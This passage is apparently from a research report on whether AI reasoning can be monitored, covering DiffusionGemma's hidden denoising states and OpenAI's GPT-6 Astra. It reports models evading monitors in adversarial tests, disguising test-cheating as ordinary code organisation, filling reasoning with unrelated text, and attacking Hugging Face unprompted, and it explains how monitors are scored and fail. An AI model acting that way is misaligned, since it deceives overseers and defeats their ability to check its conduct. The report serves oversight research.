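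A harder test would use problems that a latent model can't solve without many hidden steps, and a monitor that has never seen the behaviour it has to detect. The model should also have a reason to hide what it is doing, which none of these models had. Ferreira and colleagues ask whether the signal would survive reinforcement learning, because earlier work has shown that models can learn to evade probes on their hidden states.

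## DiffusionGemma: testing whether hidden steps can be read

The latent models that Ferreira and colleagues tested had about a billion parameters and six hidden steps. DiffusionGemma has 25 billion parameters and can take up to 48 hidden steps for each block of text it writes. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag introduced it in *DiffusionGemma* (2026) as an experimental open model from Google DeepMind that can generate text up to four times as fast. Other researchers at the company then tested how much of its hidden work people can read.

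### Writing 256 tokens at once

A text diffusion model drafts a whole block of tokens and then improves it in rounds, rather than writing one token at a time. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* gives the commercial reason for this design. When an ordinary model serves a single user, it spends most of its time loading weights from memory, so the chip has spare computing capacity that a diffusion model can use to process many positions at once.

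DiffusionGemma writes in blocks of 256 tokens, called canvases:

1. The model fills the canvas with random tokens.
2. One forward pass predicts a token for every position. Each position can attend to the prompt and to the whole canvas, including later positions.
3. The model keeps the tokens it is most certain of and replaces the rest with new random ones.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until its predictions are confident and have stopped changing, or until it reaches 48 rounds. Each round is a denoising step.
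5. It adds the finished text to the KV cache and starts a new canvas.

A token kept in one round can still change in the next, but a finished canvas is fixed.

The number of denoising steps is much like Huginn's loop count. Each step runs the same layers again, and readers can't tell from the finished text how many steps it took. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives an average of about 12 steps. With written reasoning on, the model used 9.1 steps per canvas on school mathematics and 17.1 on competitive programming.

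More steps don't always mean more reasoning. Before extra training on Sudoku, the model took about 41 steps per puzzle and solved none. Afterwards it took about 11 and solved 84%. As with Huginn, a high step count can mean that the predictions never settled.

An ordinary model produces one readable token per pass, while DiffusionGemma produces up to 256 after a dozen passes, or about 20 per pass on average. It therefore does less serial computation over a whole answer, but more between readable outputs. It is faster but less accurate than Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model it was converted from, scoring 69.1% on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition compared with 88.3%.

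### What passes between steps

The draft text is only part of what one denoising step passes to the next. The model also passes on a self-conditioning vector for each position:

s = Σ p(v) × E(v)

Here p(v) is the probability the model has just given to token v, and E(v) is the vector that represents v at the model's input. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A small network processes s, and the model adds the result to the vector for the token now on the canvas.

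Suppose the model is solving the bottle puzzle and gives one position a 60% chance of being "9" and a 30% chance of being "8". The vector there is then mostly a blend of the vectors for "9" and "8". The canvas may show a random word at that position, because the model wasn't certain enough to keep a token. At undecided positions, only the vectors carry forward useful information about the model's guesses.

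Coconut feeds back whatever vector its last layer produces, while DiffusionGemma can only feed back a weighted average of token vectors, which is tied more closely to the vocabulary. But the average has about 262,000 weights, and small differences among them could in principle carry information that no reader would notice.

### Two depths for one model

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated the model's opaque serial depth with Brown-Cohen and colleagues' program, for texts of 256,000 tokens. The answer depends on whether the states between steps count as readable:

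| Model | Readable states | Depth (upper bound) | Ratio to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | Every token | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma | Finished text and the states between steps | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma | Finished text only | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last row assumes all 48 steps. The two DiffusionGemma figures imply that each extra step adds (608,016 − 23,571) ÷ 47, or about 12,400, to the depth. At the 12 to 16 steps the model typically takes, the depth would be roughly 160,000 to 210,000. Depth hardly grows with the length of the answer, because each new canvas starts with blank vectors and receives earlier canvases only as finished text.

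The ratio of 28.6 is probably too low. In mixture-of-experts models such as these, the program counts a sorting procedure that groups tokens by expert and then undoes the grouping. Engels and colleagues point out that this procedure adds no real depth. It inflates the count more for Gemma 4's pass over 256,000 tokens than for each denoising step's pass over a 256-token canvas. Without it, the ratio should be closer to 48, the number of denoising steps.

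Under Redwood's rules, the vectors don't count as readable, so DiffusionGemma has high NLS depth. The rules treat diffusion models such as LLaDA and Dream differently because they pass only tokens between steps. Sheffield and colleagues still suspect that these models would reason less legibly than ordinary models, since their intermediate drafts may look garbled.

### Cutting the vectors down to a few tokens

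To justify the lower depth, Engels and colleagues had to show that the vectors contain little that matters beyond a few readable tokens. At every step and position, they kept the probabilities of the most likely tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, which erased any pattern among the unlikely tokens.

They then tested the model on coding, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. It scored as well as the unmodified model when they kept only the top eight tokens at each position, or only those with a probability above 3%.

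Keeping fewer tokens at each position lowered the scores, but a follow-up study, *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, attributes most of that loss to the sampling settings. The restricted model often got stuck repeating one token. It largely retained its accuracy with only the most likely token at each position when it had up to 96 steps instead of 48 and more cautious rules for keeping tokens.

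These results make it unlikely that the model usually depends on information encoded across thousands of improbable tokens. But they are averages over benchmarks, so a few unusual problems could still require the erased information. Engels and colleagues list the search for such problems as an open question.

### What the remaining tokens say

A vector printed as eight tokens may still not be understandable, so Engels and colleagues compared the intermediate tokens with the finished text for 800 real user prompts, running all 48 steps. They counted an intermediate token as explained if it matched a final token at the same position or up to ten positions away, or if it was among the 50 tokens closest in meaning to one of those final tokens.

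Even in the first steps, this explained more than 85% of the tokens with a probability above 3%. Most were early guesses at the text the model was about to write. The top-eight sets contained many more unexplained tokens, especially in late steps, when one token held nearly all the probability and the other seven were probably noise. Engels and colleagues say they can't rule out that those seven carry hidden reasoning, but the model did just as well when the 3% rule removed such tokens.

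The matching rule is generous because it covers up to 51 tokens at each of 21 positions, so as many as 1,071 tokens could count as explained. That is under half a percent of the vocabulary, but common words and punctuation would often match by chance. If the model had a hidden intermediate result, it would most likely be among the unexplained tokens.

### Does the model use what the drafts contain?

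In one case study, Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units digit. The model sometimes wrote the 3 first, worked out the following terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold", so the 3 appeared in the intermediate drafts but not in the finished text.

The order of events suggests that the model needed the 3, though this case study didn't remove it to check. *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning* describes more direct interventions. In one, the model had to pick a letter and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. It normally answered "G, J". The researchers raised the probability of H at the first position but kept G the most likely letter. One step later, the second position switched from J to K, so the model had calculated with its second most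 likely letter.

It could also shift several letters added together more often than chance. The researchers found no significant effect for multiplication or absolute values. They suggest that a shift is unusually easy to apply to a blend of letters because the shift may amount to a simple rotation inside the model.

In another test, the researchers asked the model for a palindrome made of whole words. The draft began as "All leaves fall when leaves fall all" and changed midway to "All for one and one for all". The second phrase had been gaining probability in the vectors while the first was still on the canvas. The researchers could prevent the switch by removing the second phrase's tokens from the vectors.

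So the model sometimes uses the vectors to calculate. In these cases the content was still a blend of ordinary tokens, and a person could read it by looking at the probabilities. A monitor with access to only the finished text would miss this content.

### Monitoring the finished text

Engels and colleagues also ran both models through OpenAI's open-source monitorability tests. Some tests add a hint or an opinion to the question and check whether a monitor can tell that it influenced the model. Others set problems that require a known theorem or physical law and check whether the monitor can find it in the reasoning. The monitor read the written reasoning and the answer, but not the intermediate drafts. The two models were about equally monitorable.

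DiffusionGemma did this with less written reasoning on every test. OpenAI had found that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor, so the shorter text should have made DiffusionGemma harder to monitor.

However, only six of the twelve datasets allowed a comparison. In five of the others, at least one model didn't react enough to the change in the question. One of those five tested whether a model would deliberately fail questions about dangerous knowledge. The only dataset about lying to the user couldn't be used because DiffusionGemma never lied in it. The result therefore covers hints, flattery and named theorems, but provides little evidence about deliberate concealment.

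The tests also spread the reasoning over many canvases. On the technical report's main benchmarks, DiffusionGemma's answers with written reasoning averaged about 4,000 tokens, or 16 canvases, and only finished text passed from one canvas to the next. Nobody has yet measured monitorability on problems whose reasoning fits inside a single canvas, where the hidden steps matter most.

### Reading the states without following the argument

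Engels and colleagues distinguish two kinds of transparency. A model has variable transparency if people can understand snapshots of its computation, and algorithmic transparency if they can use the snapshots to work out how it reached its answer. DiffusionGemma does better on variable transparency than on algorithmic transparency.

Researchers asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. An early step held two versions of the sentence at once, one with a two-digit answer and one with a single digit. By the fourth step the answer was 9. Over the next three steps the model filled in its working further along the canvas and corrected the answer to 8. The opening answer therefore depended on working that came after it in the text, which can't happen in an ordinary model because it writes the answer first.

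*Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning* replaced parts of the written reasoning with random tokens and counted how often the answer changed. On easy problems, the answer tended to settle before the reasoning and to stay the same despite the replacements, so the reasoning was mostly added afterwards. On harder problems, the answer usually settled later and depended on the reasoning. This fits the argument that models need written reasoning mainly for difficult tasks.

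The finished text alone cannot distinguish these cases, but a record of the denoising steps could help a monitor do so. The monitor would need much more compute, because it would have to process the predictions from every step. In their summary post, *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, Engels and colleagues judge that the model is still less algorithmically transparent than ordinary models.

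### Will this last?

Engels and colleagues conclude that DiffusionGemma keeps most of the transparency benefits of ordinary written reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues welcome this kind of work but doubt that such methods can fully replace a readable chain of thought. They predict that the methods will become less effective as models grow. They also expect models with a lot of hidden serial reasoning to think in less human ways, perhaps following several lines of thought at once or using concepts with no human equivalent.

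DiffusionGemma already shows a mild form of the first in its competing palindromes and parallel letter shifts, although each alternative was readable. The prediction about scale remains untested because the experiments cover only one model size.

The two groups also measure different things. The depth of 608,016 describes how much serial computation the design could hide, while the experiments examine how one trained model uses that capacity, which so far is mostly to draft its own text. Another model with the same depth could use it quite differently, so a good result for DiffusionGemma doesn't guarantee one for other models with the same design.

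Engels and colleagues largely accept this. They attribute their results to particular choices, especially the formula that keeps the vectors close to token vectors. They warn that other designs, larger canvases or a lot of reinforcement learning for correct answers could make the hidden states much harder to read. They add that calling a decoded vector "interpretable" could lead people to mistake deceptive reasoning for something harmless.

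DiffusionGemma's training may have made it unusually easy to read. Its developers converted it from a model that had already learned to reason in text, using less than 10% as many training tokens as the original. The follow-up study found that many tools for reading Gemma 4's activations still worked on DiffusionGemma.

The conversion did include reinforcement learning, but that stage also trained the model to finish in fewer steps. This made its predictions more certain, which leaves fewer ambiguous blends in the vectors. It also raised the number of tokens per pass from about 5 to nearly 20 and cut the length of answers almost in half. A developer who rewarded only correct answers and let the model take any number of steps would remove this pressure toward certainty.

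## GPT-6 Astra: a deployed model reported to use recurrent depth

GPT-6 Astra is a closed commercial model that OpenAI released in September 2026, so outsiders can't study its hidden states as they can with DiffusionGemma, an experiment with public weights. According to press reports, Astra runs some of its layers more than once per token. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the decline to causes other than architecture, and nobody outside the company has the measurements to check that explanation.

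### The first week of September

The Information, a technology publication, first reported Astra's use of recurrent depth on the evening of 1 September, two days before the release. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* summarizes the article as reporting that Astra's design is similar to Huginn's and that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

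That night Gary Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, warned that the new technique might make monitoring difficult or impossible. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, reported two other reactions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the story was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed to an incident in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Investigators had relied heavily on the models' chains of thought to work out what had happened.

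Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on 2 September that the depth of the computation graph for the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said he wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting a race into unmonitorability. He also conceded that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, though for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. Korbak and Balesni, whose names appear first on the 2025 monitorability paper, soon made similar statements about Astra's depth.

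This calmed some of the critics, but several of the experts Kahn contacted had been worried less about Astra itself than about other companies, which they expected to copy the technique and take it further. TNW (2026), a technology news site, noted that people on both sides of the argument had co-written the 2025 paper.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, acknowledged that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) described chain-of-thought monitoring as the company's main bet for checking whether its alignment training works in new situations, but said that OpenAI's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing".

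### What OpenAI has confirmed about the design

OpenAI has publicly given a limit on Astra's depth relative to GPT-4, but has not published the number of layers, which of them repeat, how many times they run, or whether the number of repeats can change. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers reinforcement learning but not the architecture. Elsewhere the card refers to "any architectural changes" without describing them.

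The closest thing to a confirmation of the loops is Kahn's report that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited Astra's use of them. But Kahn is paraphrasing, and his quotes from Pachocki don't mention loops. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later.

Everything more specific is inference. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra has three or four loops; its author worked on the *Think Fast* study of reasoning without a chain of thought. The post also assumes that Astra passes no hidden state between tokens beyond what an ordinary transformer passes. Pachocki's statement makes that plausible because it gives the depth of the hidden path as a fixed multiple of GPT-4's. That would make little sense for a design like the full-bandwidth transformer, where the hidden path grows with every token of the answer.

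A looped model can still write out its reasoning. Ouro's "Thinking" version does so, contrary to Kahn's claim that a looped model's only natural-language output is its final answer. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that repeating layers adds hidden computation before the next token, just as ordinary layers do, and doesn't by itself suppress the written reasoning. He compares Astra's reported design with that of Nanbeige 4.2, a small open model that runs its 22 layers twice. Nanbeige's developers found that more than two passes brought hardly any further benefit.

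### How much depth is twice GPT-4?

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's layer count either, so the limit can't be converted into steps. But it can be compared with the growth in depth that Sheffield and colleagues project from ordinary scaling, about 1.22 times a year. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half years before Astra, and at that rate depth would almost exactly double over that time (1.22^3.5 ≈ 2). A model at the top of Pachocki's range would therefore be about as deep as expected without any loops.

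If GPT-4 had a depth of 5,160, the same as the 60-layer example model, the limit for Astra would be 10,320. That is well below the open-model maximum of 17,000 and about the same as Huginn's depth at 32 loops.

The limit is less informative about a sudden change in depth between models. Pachocki's statement covers all of OpenAI's current frontier models, and "within a factor of two" can mean anything from half of GPT-4's depth to twice its depth. If GPT-5.6 Sol were near the bottom of that range and Astra near the top, Astra could be almost four times as deep as the model it replaced. There is no evidence that the gap is so large, but the statement doesn't rule it out.

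A depth limit may also achieve little unless it is very low. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher quoted in the post on Astra's architecture, has been asking experts in circuit complexity about this, and so far they agree that it is true of circuits.

### Scoring the monitor

To measure monitorability, OpenAI has a model do a task and then asks a second model, the monitor, a question about what the first model did. For Astra, the monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol. The question may be whether a hint affected the answer or which theorem or method the model used, as in the tests on DiffusionGemma. It may also be about a property of the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

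The score is called g-mean². *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, defines it as a product of two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose a hint influenced the model's answer in 100 cases and had no effect in another 100. A monitor that flags 80 of the influenced answers has a true positive rate of 0.8. If it correctly clears 90 of the others, its true negative rate is 0.9, and its score is the product of the two rates, 0.72. Because the rates are multiplied, a monitor that always gives the same verdict scores 0. For example, one that flags every answer has rates of 1 and 0. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25.

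Empty chains of thought can lower this score quickly. Suppose the model wrote nothing in a fifth of the influenced cases, and the monitor, having no reasoning to read, cleared all of them. The true positive rate would fall from 0.8 to 0.64 and the score from 0.72 to about 0.58, even if the remaining chains were as informative as before.

OpenAI excludes results based on too little data. In tests with hints, for example, it requires a detectable effect in at least 10% of cases.

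### Less text, and less in it

Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths when the monitor read only the chain of thought, and the gap narrowed as the chains got longer. Astra also scored lower at most lengths when the monitor saw everything, but it scored higher than Sol when the monitor saw only actions and final outputs.

OpenAI attributes most of the gap to how little Astra writes. Its chains of thought are shorter, they often omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. On three tests, the gap largely closed when Astra wrote more. One of these tests used health questions with missing evidence, and another used coding tasks that the model could pass only by cheating.

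Comparing chains of equal length is a fair test of whether Astra's text is less informative per word. But it makes a monitor's task look easier than it would be in practice, because Astra usually writes less than its predecessor, Sol, at the same setting. At medium reasoning effort, Astra's chains were much shorter than Sol's, and Astra scored lower on almost every test.

Two tests still showed a gap at longer lengths. One involved destructive actions, and the other added a patient's opinion to a health question. In both, the added material changed Astra's answers, but the chain of thought contained what looked like an independent reason for them. Bürger and colleagues saw something similar in their thyroid experiment.

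In the test with the patient's opinion, Astra's final answers were more open than its reasoning. They mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, which is one reason Astra scored higher when the monitor saw only outputs. OpenAI found a similar improvement on a set of encoded science questions. It attributes some of the other gains to monitor errors or, in one case, to Astra being worse at hiding a violation.

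When Astra cheated on an impossible coding task, it also often described the workaround as ordinary code organization, while GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not think this is necessarily deliberate, but the effect on a monitor is the same either way.

OpenAI describes the change as a reduced propensity and necessity for Astra to verbalize its reasoning. Architecture mainly affects necessity, so it would help to know how much of the change comes from each. These tests can't separate the two, because an empty chain of thought looks the same whether the model didn't need to write out its reasoning or was just less inclined to.

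In adversarial tests, where OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, Astra evaded monitors more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, monitors that saw both its reasoning and its actions usually did much better than those that saw only its reasoning.

The UK AI Security Institute also examined how readable Astra's reasoning was, and OpenAI included the findings in the card. Astra's written reasoning is more compressed than that of earlier OpenAI models. The institute could generally understand it but found more phrases whose meaning was unclear. It also saw preliminary signs that the text becomes less legible in the later turns of a long task. People outside OpenAI normally get only summaries of the reasoning, and in the institute's tests, up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

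### Control over the written reasoning

CoT controllability is a model's ability to follow instructions about its own chain of thought. OpenAI measures it with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a benchmark question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain keywords or using only lowercase letters. Low scores are reassuring because a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning when asked would probably also struggle to hide a plan.

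Longer chains are harder to control, so the fairest comparison uses chains of similar length. These are OpenAI's results for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Chains that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The UK institute's own test gave 93% for Astra and 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In one example, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models not to think about the question in their reasoning. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol discussed the instruction and then named a candidate anyway. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and still answered correctly. The example shows how controllability can depend on the ability to answer without written reasoning, since a model can fill its chain of thought with unrelated text only if it doesn't need that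 space to find the answer.

### Estimating how much Astra can do without writing

The institute also estimated Astra's no-CoT time horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It warned that the estimate might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. The institute's December figures, reported by 凤凰网科技, were about 40 minutes for Astra and 6 for earlier models. By these figures, Astra's time horizon was roughly seven to nine times as long as those of the models it was compared with.

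The *Think Fast* team ran Astra on its own, broader set of tests on 7 September. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes and a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The team had earlier estimated 3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

The range is wide because Astra scored too high for the benchmarks to measure its horizon precisely. Gould and colleagues estimate a horizon by fitting a curve that shows how success falls as tasks take humans longer, then finding where it crosses 50%. Astra got at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 did so on four, and the set contains few long tasks. The fitted curve was therefore nearly flat, so a small change in its slope moved the crossing point by hours.

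The team tried several repairs:

| Data used | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 31 short-answer benchmarks | 2.5 hours | 13 minutes to no useful upper limit |
| The same, without the saturated benchmarks | 9 minutes | not given |
| All 31, plus ten imaginary benchmarks that Astra fails | 19 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
| The same, plus six benchmarks with longer answers | 25 minutes | 13 minutes to 1.3 hours |

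The imaginary benchmarks contain tasks that would take a person 2 to 96 hours, and the team assumes that Astra would fail all of them. It would be surprising if Astra could do four days' work in one pass. But the choice of ten benchmarks is arbitrary and affects the result. The median estimate is about 40 minutes with three benchmarks and over an hour with one.

The horizon also depends heavily on how reliable the model has to be. With the imaginary benchmarks included, Astra's horizon at 80% reliability is only about a minute and a half.

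Raw accuracy avoids the problems of curve fitting, though not of saturation. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of 37 benchmarks, and its average score was 19.5 percentage points higher. These are some of the results, with both models answering without a chain of thought:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chained lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
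| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64% | 89% |
| A-level multiple choice | 81% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

The comparison is not quite even, because the team gave Astra a new prompt that was better at getting immediate answers. But the prompt seems unlikely to explain a rise from 1% to 55%.

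Filler tokens still help Astra on competition mathematics, where a count from 1 to 500 raised its score by about 12 points. On a numerical strategy test, however, even ten filler tokens lowered its score by 14 points. The estimates in the table were made without filler, so Astra's horizon on mathematics would probably be longer with it.

Even the low end of the probable range is far ahead of the team's forecast. The median prediction, based on data up to April 2026, was that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If horizons had kept doubling once a year, as they had earlier, going from 3 minutes to between 15 and 40 would have taken roughly two to four years.

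All these figures are for Astra. OpenAI has since added to the card an appendix on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

### Could extra depth explain the jump?

Gould and colleagues' correlation, one doubling of the horizon for every 1.3-fold increase in layers, gives a rough test. A tenfold rise is 3.3 doublings, so by this rule it would take 1.3^3.3, or about 2.4 times as many layers. The same calculation for other figures gives:

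| Comparison | Rise in horizon | Extra depth needed |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute in September, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.6 times | 2.3 times |
| UK institute in December, Astra and earlier models | 6.7 times | 2.1 times |
| *Think Fast* team, Astra and GPT-5.5 | 5 to 13 times | 1.8 to 2.7 times |

If GPT-5.6 Sol was about as deep as GPT-4, Astra can be at most twice as deep as Sol under Pachocki's limit. By the 1.3-fold rule, doubling the depth would multiply Sol's horizon by about six, from 3.6 minutes to around 22, which would account for much of the jump but not all of it. If Sol was shallower than GPT-4, Astra could be 2.4 times as deep as Sol within that limit, and depth could account for the whole jump.

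Those calculations assume the rule is accurate, which favors the depth explanation. The post on Astra's architecture mentions several confounders, and its author, who helped produce the figure, isn't very confident in the precise number. If depth has less effect than the correlation suggests, Astra would need more of it than the table shows.

The calculations also count each loop as a new set of layers. The same author expects loops to raise the horizon more slowly than new layers would, because a loop adds no parameters. In the small-model experiments by Zhu and colleagues, however, a model that ran three layers four times did better on long chains of arithmetic than a model with 12 separate layers. Loops could therefore help less than new layers on most tasks but more on tasks that require repeating an operation many times.

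Astra's results across tasks partly fit that second possibility. *Think Fast* points out that the improvement was greatest on tasks that need serial reasoning, such as chained lookups. Crosswords, which draw more on stored knowledge, improved much less. Looping produces roughly this pattern in small models, since running the same layers again doesn't add capacity to store facts.

But other results don't fit as well. Sudoku needs many dependent steps, and Astra gained only six points on it. The chained lookups don't require unusual depth either. Astra could follow chains of up to ten steps without an error. Kohli and colleagues measured a rate of one fact for every two layers, so ten steps would need only about 20 layers, and an ordinary large model has several times that many. GPT-5.5 may have had enough layers but not learned to use them for this task.

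### What OpenAI's denial covers

OpenAI writes in the card that it is "quite confident" that differences in architecture did not cause the changes in chain-of-thought controllability. It is also fairly confident that direct grading of the chain of thought, which could have taught the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, did not exert significant pressure. OpenAI is still investigating what caused the changes.

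OpenAI has a good argument on controllability. Astra's controllability rose especially during reinforcement learning, and a model's architecture normally stays the same during that stage. In March, OpenAI had reported that controllability fell with additional post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Something about the training, or how the model responded to it, must have changed. The architecture can't be the only cause, though it could still have affected how much the model learned from training.

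The statement in the card doesn't cover the rest of the decline, however. OpenAI makes no comparable claim there about Astra's ability to reason without writing, which extra depth would be expected to improve. OpenAI reports that controllability rises with this ability, and a model that needs less written reasoning loses less by producing the short and empty chains that lowered Astra's score. So even if looping had no direct effect on controllability or on the text, it could have affected them indirectly by making the text less necessary.

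Pachocki's statement of 2 September is broader, because it concerns chain-of-thought monitoring as a whole. But a trend that doesn't depend on architectural changes can still get worse because of them. His essay names three causes of the decline:

- Models now reason in the middle of talking to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself unsupervised.
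- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining lets models do more without writing anything down.

Pachocki doesn't list architecture as a cause. The first cause he lists could help explain why controllability now rises during reinforcement learning, although he doesn't make that connection.

### The case for pretraining

In November, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues published the fullest evidence for the third cause, the link between a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought and the perplexity of its base model (the model right after pretraining). They call this ability and controllability imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

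This supports OpenAI's account of the general trend. But Wang and colleagues partly credit "some architectural changes", which somewhat weakens the claim that architecture is irrelevant. draganover likewise says Astra's reported loops could add to the effect of better pretraining.

Raschka grants that a model with more recurrent passes might write fewer reasoning tokens, but says that a developer would get the same effect by making the model larger. If he is right, we would expect short chains of thought from either recurrence or a larger model, so the length of Astra's doesn't help tell which is the cause.

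The UK institute's December report shows that the problem extends beyond Astra. The full technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The models tested included Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 as well as Astra, and the improvement in controllability was common to recent models. The institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

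Controllability rose in models from several developers, so the rise probably has causes they share, such as larger training runs, and a design choice at OpenAI is a less likely explanation. But the other developers don't publish their architectures either, so they aren't a clean comparison group. The jump in mathematics without written working stands out more than the rise in controllability, since no model the institute had tested earlier came near Astra's 40 minutes. An unusually large improvement in pretraining or a new architecture could explain that jump.

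Neither UK AISI nor *Think Fast* has tried to separate the two. Their tests measure what a finished model can do, which is the right thing to know when deciding how to monitor it. But many things changed at once between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, so these tests can't isolate the effect of any one change.

### A comparison that could settle it

One option is to plot perplexity against the no-CoT horizon. draganover asks all the leading developers to publish this relationship, as OpenAI has done. If Astra's horizon were well above the line for models without loops, better text prediction alone couldn't explain it. If Astra were on the line, the loops could still be contributing to its horizon, because looping can itself lower perplexity. Part of what looks like better pretraining could therefore be the effect of the architecture.

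Another option is to keep the weights fixed and vary only the number of loops. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) does this with two Ouro models on eight tasks and scores how well a monitor can follow the written reasoning at each setting. Between four and eight loops, the change in monitorability was not significantly correlated with the length of the chain of thought or with the change in task performance. These results don't support explaining the change in monitorability by either factor. Similar factors also complicate the comparison between Astra and Sol.

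The method is harder to apply to a model that has only run with a fixed number of loops. Ouro was trained with four loops, and its answers get worse with eight. Reducing the number of loops in Astra could damage it in the same way, so a fall in its no-CoT horizon would partly reflect that damage and make the loops look more important than they are.

The most informative comparison would therefore use models trained for the purpose. OpenAI could train a looped model and an ordinary one on the same data with the same compute, then give both the same reinforcement learning. A third model, with as many separate layers as the looped one runs in total, would show whether repeating layers has a different effect from adding separate ones. These models could be much smaller than Astra, though the result would be more convincing if it held at several sizes. For each model, OpenAI would publish the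 depth, perplexity, no-CoT horizon, controllability score and g-mean² at equal reasoning effort.

If the looped model and the ordinary model had the same horizon at the same perplexity, OpenAI would be right that the architecture has no special effect, and looping would matter only as another way to improve text prediction. A longer horizon for the looped model would mean that the loops themselves allow extra hidden reasoning. No such comparison appears to be public for Astra or any other model of its size.

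## Proposals to report or limit hidden depth

OpenAI has described Astra's depth only as a ratio to GPT-4's, and no outside body has publicly confirmed that ratio. In 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research between them advised developers to report hidden depth and to prefer designs that keep it low, but none of them set a maximum.

### What the three organisations recommend

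The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published the issue brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* on 27 January 2026. The brief advises, "All else equal, prefer architectures that require CoTs for serial reasoning". This preference applies until interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal states, can give similar insight, and the Forum says other considerations may override it. For example, the brief recommends turning down a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its chain of thought much less legible.

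Developers can interpret that wording broadly because the Forum doesn't define how much serial reasoning should require text. Any model with a fixed number of loops needs written text for a long enough calculation, so even Huginn at 64 loops arguably complies.

The UK institute gave its advice in May in *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. The paper draws on interviews with 25 experts and finds that current oversight is likely to erode unless developers act. According to Taylor's summary post, it recommends that developers preserve text-based reasoning and memory where possible, and keep logs good enough to reconstruct worrying behaviour. Developers should also state which properties their safety arguments rely on, such as what a model can do in a single forward pass, then measure those properties and forecast whether they will last. The experts disagreed about whether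 latent-reasoning architectures will become dominant.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) appeared a week after Astra's release and is much more specific. Redwood asks companies for:

- regular reports on the rough distribution of opaque serial depth across their near-frontier models, which a third party verifies
- regular evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training, which outside experts review and supplement with their own experiments
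- a published policy on which architectures could allow much more latent reasoning, what evidence would clear them, and how the company trades performance against monitorability

"Near-frontier" covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The term includes research prototypes that a company never releases, partly because an architecture is easier to drop early in its development.

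The third party could interview employees instead of inspecting the architecture, and employees could also report false statements to it directly. This would protect trade secrets, but it depends on employees knowing the true figures and being willing to speak.

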